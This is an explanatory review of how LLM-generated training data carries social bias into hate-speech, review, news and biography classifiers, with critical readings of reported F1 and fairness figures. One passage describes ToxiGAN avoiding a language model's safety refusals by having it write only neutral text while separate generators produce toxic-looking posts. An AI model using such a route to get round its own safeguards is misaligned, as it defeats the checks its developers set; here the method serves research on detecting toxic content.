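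The researchers also tried repeating the real examples, which takes much less computation than generating new ones. On a collection of tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.655 with 500 real examples. Adding generated text raised it to between 0.692 and 0.716, depending on the prompting method, while repetition raised it to 0.725. With 2,000 real examples, F1 was 0.770 without any additions and between 0.766 and 0.773 with generated text. Results for the other collections varied, and the researchers advise against adding generated text because its gains are unreliable.

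The generated posts also changed which words signalled offence. In one collection, "fucking" went from the 10,203rd most informative word to the 4th, which is useful for a classifier that detects offensive language. But "girl", "gay", "woman" and "jews" also became more informative in several experiments. On HateCheck, classifiers that started with 500 real examples got better at detecting hate that contains slurs or swear words, but worse at recognising reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs. Repeating the real examples had the same drawback, so the generated text may not have caused it. Training longer on so few examples may have been enough to make the classifiers rely on single words.

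### How filtering can preserve a bias

GPT-2 sometimes writes a harmless post when it should write an offensive one, or the reverse. Casula and Tonelli therefore kept a generated post only if a classifier trained on the real examples agreed with its intended label. This removes many mislabeled posts, but it can also remove the examples that would correct a bias.

Suppose GPT-2 generates 100 harmless and 100 hateful posts containing the word "gay", and the filtering classifier flags 40 of the harmless posts and 90 of the hateful ones. The developer keeps the 60 harmless posts that the classifier passed and the 90 hateful ones that it flagged, which raises the hateful share of posts with "gay" from 50% to 60%. Filtering also removes the 40 harmless posts that the classifier got wrong, from which it would have learned the most.

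Filtering can also remove nearly all the synthetic posts for one label. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, used GPT-3 Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, to write about 40,000 posts per label for each of six collections. For one collection of tweets, they kept 41,790 of the 43,479 posts intended as harmless but only 1,521 of the 42,540 intended as toxic. They suspect that OpenAI's safeguards stopped the model from writing hateful posts.

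Adding all the remaining posts to that collection lowered F1 from 92.6% to 84.2%. Much of the drop probably came from the large number of harmless posts, because when the researchers balanced the two labels, F1 was 87.7% with generated text and 87.8% without it. Generated text did not improve results on any of the four English hate-speech collections. It did help a classifier that detects condescending language about vulnerable people, which contains little open hate. F1 rose from 71.5% to 73.7% when the researchers used generated text only to enlarge the smaller class, but they did not test whether the gain was significant. These overall scores do not show whether any group's false positives changed.

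Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, avoid a language model's safeguards by having it write only neutral text. Separate, smaller generators learn to write posts that differ from this text in meaning but still resemble real toxic posts. They kept half of each training set and filled the rest with generated posts. BERT's average F1 over four collections rose from 53.2% to 55.2%, compared with 54.7% for translating real toxic posts into German and back. They left fairness between dialects and groups for later work. It needs testing because a generator can easily move away from neutral text by mentioning a group that the neutral text does not.

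### 67,000 examples balanced by group

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger experiment, motivated by the fact that hate-speech classifiers often do well on one collection and badly on another. Llama Guard 3's F1, for example, fell from 85.3% on HateBenchSet to 55.5% on Measuring Hate Speech. The F1 of Cardiff-RoBERTa, a classifier trained on 13 collections of hate speech, ranged from 90.8% to 68.8%. The researchers blame training sets that are small, come from one platform or cover some groups much better than others.

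To get more varied text, the researchers had language models write in the voices of different characters. They took long posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum known for extremism, and had GPT-4o describe the likely author of each. They added descriptions from a general collection and selected 2,285 that differed as much as possible. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each character expressed positive or negative views about each of 34 groups. After the researchers removed refusals, 791,283 texts remained.

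Six automatic judges voted on every text, and the researchers labelled it hateful if at least four agreed. By this rule, 27.0% of the texts about Jews were hateful, compared with 3.5% of those about atheists. A classifier trained on all the texts could have learned to treat "Jews" as a sign of hate, much as Jigsaw's early models treated "gay". The researchers therefore drew up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of harmless ones. Only atheists and straight people had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts, which gives

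2 × (32 × 1,000 + 872 + 854) = 67,452 examples.

Half the texts about each group are hateful, so the group's name does not predict the label. This removes the imbalance between groups that Dixon and colleagues found in the Wikipedia comments. But every text is about some group, so the classifier cannot learn from this set how texts that mention a group differ from texts that mention none. Hate is also much rarer on most websites than in this training set, so the classifier may flag too many texts unless the developer raises the cut-off.

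The harmless half may also be too easy to classify. The prompts asked for positive or negative opinions, so the harmless texts likely include a lot of praise and mild criticism. News reports, jokes within a group and texts that quote hate speech to condemn it are probably much rarer, although classifiers often flag them by mistake.

### Older classifiers in the selection and labelling

The researchers chose 4chan posts that Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity. Perspective has its own biases, but their effect here should be indirect, because the posts are not in the training set and influence only which characters the language models imitate. The selection was also rough. One post that scored 0.73 complains that left-wingers attack the rich but adore millionaire actors, which does not really attack an identity group. Still, in a test with one of the language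 models, characters based on the 4chan posts led to hateful text about three times as often as the general ones did (21.3% of texts against 6.8%).

Bias in the judges could matter more, because their votes became the labels. Two of the six judges were Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service, and the others were general language models. Requiring four votes protects against one judge's errors but not against errors that most of the judges share. The researchers tested the voting rule on 14,385 posts from *HateXplain* that people had labelled hateful or normal. Its accuracy was 82.6%, its precision 74.2% and its recall 91.8%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the normal posts.

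The labels seem more accurate on the generated texts. Three people judged 400 of these texts, and the majority judgment matched the automatic label 87% of the time. All three agreed on 281 texts, and the automatic label matched their judgment on 276 of those. Zhang and colleagues do not break these figures down by group, so the figures cannot show whether the judges treated harmless texts about some groups more harshly.

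### Results on four outside collections

The researchers trained several classifiers on the 67,452 examples and tested them on four collections from other sources. Meta built Llama Guard 3 on one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, which is a general language model. DeBERTa-v3, a relative of BERT, is much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows F1 in per cent.

| Classifier | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
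|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, only prompted | 78.3 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the synthetic text | 85.8 | 77.1 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, as published | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained further on the synthetic text | 87.1 | 74.1 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 79.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on the synthetic text | 88.9 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 77.5 |

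Llama's average rose by 7.7 points, with similar gains on every collection. The gap between its best and worst collections therefore barely changed, from 17.5 points before training to 17.8 afterwards.

The comparison also favours the synthetic text, because the untrained Llama had only a prompt, and any sensible set of labelled examples might have improved it. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had already been trained on labelled posts, gained only half a point on average. It improved on three collections but lost 6.2 points on Davidson, a set of tweets found with terms from Hatebase. Its high original score on Davidson may mean that it had already been trained on similar tweets or even the same ones.

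The DeBERTa result suggests that synthetic text can replace a good deal of human labelling. Although DeBERTa had no earlier training on hate speech, it scored within a point of the published Cardiff-RoBERTa. It also processed 520 texts a second on one graphics processor, 11 times as many as Qwen3-32B, a large language model with an average F1 of 78.9%.

For these tests, the researchers removed posts that raters had called offensive but not hateful, which are among the hardest to classify. The scores therefore do not show how often a classifier mistakes rudeness or swearing for hate. HateBenchSet is machine-written, but the other three collections contain posts by people.

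Synthetic text may be most useful when a new subject appears and nobody has labelled any posts about it. The researchers generated 540 examples about six recent subjects, including vaccines, the Capitol riot and hatred of older people. Training on these raised Llama's F1 on real posts about the same subjects from 61.0% to 76.7%. For hatred of older people, it rose from 49.8% to 68.5%.

### Results by group

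For results by group, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, and the twelve groups in HateBenchSet where it did badly. They compared prompting alone, training on about 2,000 texts about the group in question, and training on the full set. These are some of the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Texts about | Only prompted | Trained on that group | Trained on all 34 groups |
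|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Muslims | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Black people | 39.3 | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| People with physical disabilities | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Training on all the groups worked best for each of the twelve. The researchers conclude that learning about hate against one group helps a classifier recognise hate against others. This is plausible, since many insults and threats work the same way whatever the target. But the full set is also more than 30 times as large, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from variety and how much from size.

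A separate test with DeBERTa kept the training set at 10,000 examples. With text from one language model, increasing the number of groups from 5 to 34 raised the average F1 on the four collections from 72.4% to 74.7%. Keeping 5 groups but using text from all eight language models raised it from 72.4% to 76.4%. Variety therefore helped, although the paper's text and tables give somewhat different figures for these runs. The researchers also report a gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, but that figure appears to compare 10,000 examples with 2,000.

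The paper gives no false positive rates by group, so these figures don't show how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless mentions of each group. F1 is not a substitute for those rates. If half the texts about a group are hateful, a program that flags every text has an F1 of 67%, about the same as the trained model's score for Asian people. With the same split, the 68% for gay people could come from a classifier that catches 55% of the hateful texts and wrongly flags 7% of the harmless ones, or from one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 75%.

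## What a generating model passes on to a classifier

A developer who asks a language model for a review of a kitchen knife may specify only the product and whether the review should be positive. The model adds everything else, including who bought the knife and who does the cooking. If the cook is nearly always a woman, a classifier trained on thousands of these reviews can learn to associate women with cooking, even though the developer's instructions never mentioned gender.

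A teacher model can also pass on bias without writing any text, when a student model learns to copy its scores. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports an experiment with photographs of faces. A student trained on its own was about equally accurate across races, while its teacher was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. Training the student to imitate the teacher raised its overall accuracy, but raised it less for that group, so a gap opened. The same could happen to a text classifier that learns from a teacher's labels.

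### How a teacher writes product reviews

Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SYNTHESIZRR*, used real Amazon listings to make generated reviews more varied. In one of their tasks, the classifier had to assign reviews to 23 product categories. They started with 50 human reviews per category, or 1,150 in all, and turned them into a training set of 8,000 generated reviews:

1. A search program compares each human review with 15 million product records and retrieves up to 50 similar ones. It keeps records whose embeddings have a cosine similarity to the review of between 0.4 and 0.9, because anything closer may be a duplicate.
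2. The program pairs some of the human reviews with records that match them well. These pairs show the teacher what to do.
3. The teacher, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, receives one retrieved record, three of the pairs and the category of the original review. It writes a new review based on the record.
4. The student, a DeBERTa-v3 model, learns to predict the categories of the generated reviews.

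One record describes a right-angled microphone for laptops. The teacher turned it into a review by someone who had used the microphone in online meetings for two months and noticed some distortion when moving around. The teacher added the meetings, the two months and the distortion to the details in the listing.

For comparison, Divekar and Durrett also tried plain prompting, in which the teacher sees 32 human reviews but no product record. The table shows how accurately the students classified real reviews by product category and, in a second task, as positive or negative.

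| Student trained on | Product category | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| The human training set | 81.5% | 95.3% |
| Only the small set of human reviews used as a starting point | 71.7% | 90.9% |
| Reviews from plain prompting | 68.6% | 90.9% |
| Reviews based on retrieved listings | 72.4% | 91.0% |

Retrieval beat plain prompting by 3.8 points on product categories. But the 8,000 generated reviews added less than a point over training the student on the 1,150 human reviews alone. For classifying reviews as positive or negative, generating text made almost no difference. The benefit also depends on the teacher. With Claude Instant in place of Llama 2, the same retrieval method lowered accuracy on product categories from 68.8% to 65.4%.

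### Variety and social bias

Retrieval did make the reviews much more varied. Divekar and Durrett counted the different names in 8,000 reviews of each kind.

| Different names of | Human reviews | Plain prompting | Retrieved listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 3,943 | 480 | 2,718 |
| People | 3,952 | 400 | 1,528 |
| National, religious and political groups | 319 | 43 | 137 |

The last row matters most for social bias. Counting repeats, the human reviews mention such groups 843 times, the reviews from plain prompting 94 times and those based on listings 319 times. If the mentions were spread evenly over the 23 categories, each category would have about 37, 4 and 14 respectively. With only four mentions in a category, a phrase that the teacher happens to repeat could lead the student to associate a nationality with a kind of product. The training data would also contain few neutral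 mentions that could correct an association from the student's own pretraining. Dixon and colleagues blamed a similar shortage for the errors with "gay".

None of this measures social bias. When Divekar and Durrett discuss bias in generated text, they mostly mean that language models overuse popular names. Their main experiments do not compare the student models' error rates for reviews by men and women, or for reviews that mention different groups. Naming more groups in the reviews could reduce or introduce bias, depending on what the reviews say about them. Even mentioning each group equally often would not show that the classifier is fair. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) points out that a model trained on a synthetic dataset that looks fair can still make unfair predictions.

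### What comes back in with the listings

In plain prompting, the teacher draws on its training and the example reviews. Retrieval adds text written by sellers. If a listing describes a toy kitchen as a gift for girls, the teacher may well write a review as a girl's parent, and the student could then learn to associate girls with that category. A coincidence in one of the human starting reviews could also recur in several synthetic ones, because each starting review leads to about seven generated reviews on average (8,000 divided by 1,150). For example, if a reviewer happens to mention his wife, the search may favour listings aimed at women.

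The image captions examined by Elazar and colleagues suggest that listings can also contain offensive words, for example in a book title or a T-shirt slogan. It is unknown how much of this language would reach the student. A teacher trained to avoid offensive language might leave it out, and Llama 2 was instructed to write about the product rather than copy the listing.

Divekar and Durrett warn that false statements in the retrieved documents could mislead the student, and suggest that a person remove such documents before the teacher uses them. The same check could catch stereotyped or offensive listings. Retrieval has an advantage over plain prompting here because a developer can trace each generated review to one product record. To find out whether a stereotype came from the sellers or the teacher, a researcher could also edit the records, regenerate the reviews and retrain the student.

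### Where generated news takes place

Language models can leave out some places almost entirely. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, asked ChatGPT to write New York Times articles on 26 topics, giving it only the topic. Of the articles, 68.01% were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa. In a training set of 9,000 articles, 0.69% is about 62, or two or three per topic. A classifier trained on that set would have little chance to learn what African news about a federal budget, for example, looks like.

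These percentages are approximate. A program assigned the continents, and when the researchers labelled 100 of the generated articles by hand, its labels matched theirs on 82. They attribute the mismatches to articles with no clear location. Real New York Times articles were also heavily weighted towards North America, so ChatGPT may partly have reproduced the weighting of the newspaper it was told to imitate. But among articles about tennis, the real ones were set in North America much more often than in Oceania, while the generated ones were set in Oceania much more often.

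Yu and colleagues then added requirements to the prompt, choosing a continent, subtopic, length and writing style at random for each article. ChatGPT followed the location instruction in 96% of the articles they checked, which made the continents fairly even. The student's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.3%, close to the 83.8% from human articles. Because the subtopics, lengths and styles changed as well, we cannot attribute the improvement to the continents. The researchers also did not compare accuracy on news from different continents, so it is unclear whether the imbalance had harmed the classifier.

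"Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator" measured regional bias only in news. Its prompts for Amazon reviews included randomly chosen requirements for the brand, product, customer's experience, length and style, but none for a social group. Adding these requirements raised the classifier's accuracy on product categories from 57.3% to 66.1%, compared with 82.2% when it was trained on human reviews. A developer could add the reviewer's gender or age in the same way, but this would correct only how often each group appears, and the generating model could still have women review hand cream and men review power tools.

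Generated news can have a political slant as well. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, had nine language models write 56,700 articles from the descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. Models trained to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias and differed markedly from base models, which lack that training. This is a problem for anyone choosing a teacher, because a teacher has to follow instructions to write text that fits a given label. The size of the bias is hard to establish because the researchers detected it partly with language models that also showed political bias when classifying articles.

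### Six kinds of biased biography

Counting the names and places in a generated training set does not show what a classifier learns from it. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* tests this by mixing generated text into human text and training on the result. The same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, generates the text and is trained on the mixture.

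The researchers used prompts to bias the generated text on purpose. Some prompts describe one person, which they call contextual bias. Others compare two people and ask for a biography of the outstanding one, which they call contrastive bias. Both types can state one attribute (such as gender), several (such as gender, age and culture), or only a name, which makes six kinds of biased prompt. The researchers also used neutral prompts that give no hint of gender.

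For gender, they trained the model on 3,600 biographies of people in six professions, including nurses and software engineers. Generated biographies made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training set. The human-written biographies came from *Bias in Bios*, and the test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

Adding generated biographies made the model better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. This happened with every kind of bias and at every share of generated text, even 5%. Accuracy for women fell further when the generation prompts had compared two people. When asked to recommend a salary for each person, the models suggested higher salaries for both sexes after training on generated text, but the increase was usually larger for men.

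With neutral prompts, which gave no instruction about gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer. Accuracy for women still fell, so a shortage of women in the generated text does not explain the drop. The researchers found that generated and human biographies usually have quite different embeddings, and suggest that this mismatch contributes to the harm. Generated text also replaced human text, because the total stayed at 3,600 biographies. At a share of 50%, the classifier learned from half as many real biographies, which may account for some of the loss.

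### Better at spam, worse at misogyny

In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the model answer survey questions about politics, religion and other subjects as if it were a person influenced by Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. They mixed these answers with those of real people and tested the resulting models on 16 collections of texts in the four languages.

Average F1 usually rose for spam, vulgar language, offensive language and general hate speech when generated text made up 10% or 20% of the training data. For tasks such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, it fell even at small shares and kept falling as the share grew. A developer who tested only for offensive language might therefore conclude that the generated text had helped, even though the classifier had got worse at recognising abuse of women and gay people. The training data consisted of opinions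 rather than labelled abuse, so a classifier trained on generated hate speech might behave differently.

With another model, generated text shifted the gender bias in favour of women instead. The researchers took 89,600 real biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in seven professions, replaced half of them with generated ones and trained GPT-4o-mini on the mixture. The model then recommended lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women than before, and chose men less often when picking a job candidate. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's training for fairness had made the model favour historically disadvantaged groups and that the generated text strengthened this tendency, but they cannot check this without access to OpenAI's training data.

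### Three attempts at a remedy

The researchers tried three ways of keeping the bias out of the student. The simplest was to put a sentence in front of each generated text warning that it might be biased. The next was to replace words that name a group, such as "Arabic", with a blank. The third changes the training itself by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = (average embedding of human examples − average embedding of generated examples)².

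This rewards the model for representing the two kinds of text alike.

None of the three methods worked everywhere. The warning did best with gender bias and classification, and when half of the training data was generated. Replacing group words helped most when 5% of the data was generated and when the prompts had openly compared two people. It helped less at higher shares, probably because the text contained subtler clues to the group. The same weakness appeared when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted gendered words from biographies. The penalty worked well for classification and at shares of 5% and 10%, but it compares only averages, so it can miss errors that cancel out, such as when generated text describes women too narrowly and men too broadly.

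Reading the generated examples and discarding the offensive ones is not a complete safeguard either. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that harmless-looking generated text can also carry social bias into a model trained on it.

### A model retrained on its own biographies

More and more text on the web comes from language models, so a future model may learn partly from the output of earlier ones. If each model exaggerates a stereotype slightly, the exaggeration could build up. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found that over several generations of such training, models can lose accuracy and fairness, and minorities can become rarer in the data.

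To test this, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from *Bias in Bios*, balanced across the 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they had the model generate a new set of biographies and trained it on that set.

They generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model receives the first 30 tokens of a human biography and completes it. In few-shot generation, it receives three human biographies as examples and writes a new one for a given profession. After each round, the model had to choose between two professions for real people it had not seen in training, such as nurse or physician. The researchers summarised the equal-opportunity gaps as

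gap = √[ (1/28) Σ (TPR for men − TPR for women)² ],

where the sum runs over the professions. Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, and it gives the largest gaps the most weight.

The table shows this gap in percentage points, followed by the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the results after the researchers kept training the model on the original human biographies.

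| Further rounds of training | Seeded generation | Few-shot generation | Human biographies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2; 42.1% | 13.2; 42.1% | 13.2; 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8; 42.0% | 16.4; 40.6% | 12.6; 40.3% |
| 2 | 15.4; 39.5% | 18.8; 38.8% | 11.3; 38.2% |
| 3 | 15.9; 35.5% | 15.6; 29.2% | 12.4; 36.3% |
| 4 | 20.4; 33.8% | 13.9; 26.9% | 12.6; 34.6% |
| 5 | 19.4; 32.1% | 13.5; 24.6% | not reported |

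The comparison with human text is the most convincing part of the experiment. Training for longer on human biographies did not widen the gap, so the generated text must be responsible for most of the increase. In a second version of the experiment, each round restarted from an earlier model instead of continuing with the latest one. In both versions, and with both ways of generating text, the gap was above 13.2 after all 20 rounds.

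### Which professions changed

A few professions account for much of the rise. In the fourth round of seeded generation, interior designers, attorneys and physicians together contributed 55% of the sum of squares. The model's gap in favour of male attorneys grew fairly steadily, from 21 points to 49 after five rounds. Nurses show the clearest stereotype. The model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start, and 43 points less often by the end.

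Other changes look like noise. The gap for physicians fell from 15 points to 5 in the third round, then rose to 44 and fell back to 12. If it had stayed at 15, the overall figure for the fourth round would have been 18.8 instead of 20.4. For the occupation of model, the advantage switched from men to women and back. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that retraining strengthens existing associations rather than adding arbitrary noise, but their figures contain both.

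In seeded generation, the opening words often reveal the person's gender, so the share of women in each profession probably changes little from round to round, but the rest of the biography does change. One human-written biography of a dietitian goes on to mention Pilates, a wellness business and her four children. The later generated versions instead give her a series of degrees, hospitals and research interests. If such details become more uniform within each profession and gender, a model can easily learn to rely on them. That would fit Steed and colleagues' suggestion that bias in this dataset comes from how biographies describe men and women, as well as from how many there are of each.

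### Whether bias rises before quality falls

Proskurina and colleagues argue that the bias grows before the usual signs of declining quality appear, which would make it a hidden danger. Part of their evidence is that perplexity kept improving. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens. In the seeded runs it fell from 16.1 to 10.6. However, the researchers calculated it on each round's own training data. A model that writes increasingly uniform biographies and is then tested on them will score better, even if it gets worse at predicting what people write. Perplexity also fell to 12.0 with human biographies, because the model saw the same texts again and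 again. So these figures do not show that quality held up.

General knowledge fell in every round. In the first round of seeded generation it dropped by 0.2 points while the gap grew by 2.7, which matches the order the researchers describe, with bias worsening first. But this is a single step, and with human biographies the gap varied by 1.9 points between rounds for no particular reason. After the first round, bias and general knowledge worsened together. In the seeded runs, the fall in general knowledge also has little to do with generated text, because four further rounds on human biographies lowered the score almost as much.

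With few-shot generation, the gap peaked in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth, which contradicts the idea of a steady build-up. By then, the model performed at chance level on general knowledge and chose the right profession only 71.7% of the time, down from 80.1%. A small gap can simply mean that the classifier is poor, as with SiftNinja on HateCheck. For attorneys, the gap fell from 44 points to almost nothing, as it would if the model always answered "attorney".

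The version that restarted each round from an earlier model supports the claim better. With few-shot generation, the gap rose to 19.7 by the fourth round while accuracy on professions rose to 83.4%, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed the growing bias. General knowledge fell by less than 3 points.

The other measures of bias moved in opposite directions. The score on SoFA, a test that compares how likely a model rates the same stereotype with different identity terms, doubled over five rounds of seeded generation. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of pairs in which the model rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. The experiment covers one small model and gender in English biographies, and the researchers say that larger models may behave differently.

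### Mixing human and generated text

Few developers would train a classifier only on its own output, so results for a mixture of human and model data are more relevant in practice. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models whose predictions end up in their later training data. It finds that bias is more likely to remain stable if a larger share of the examples comes from people, and if training produces models about as biased as their data.

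A simple calculation shows why both matter. Let b₀ be the bias in human text, h the share of human text in each round and δ the extra bias that each round of training adds. If bₜ is the bias after round t, then

bₜ₊₁ = h b₀ + (1 − h) bₜ + δ,

and the bias eventually settles at b₀ + δ/h. Suppose δ is 2 percentage points. With half human text, the bias settles 4 points above that of human text, and with a tenth it settles 20 points above. With no human text it rises by 2 points in every round and never settles. Real models will not follow this exactly, since δ can change from round to round, but even a modest share of human text should limit how far the bias can build up.

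Mixing human text with generated text does not remove the bias, though. The study of bias inheritance trained Llama for several rounds on equal parts human and generated biographies, using neutral prompts. The gap between the salaries it recommended for men and women widened from round to round, and its accuracy at recognising professions eventually fell for both. Proskurina and colleagues' seeded biographies also have human openings, and on average only 52% of each text is generated. The gap still grew, although general knowledge fell much less than with few-shot generation.

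For shop text, the results from mixing generated and human reviews cover only accuracy. When Yu and colleagues added generated reviews to the full set of human ones, accuracy on Amazon's product categories rose from 82.2% to 84.0% with the varied prompts and fell to 81.9% with the plain ones. A shop that already has many human reviews therefore gains little accuracy from adding generated ones.
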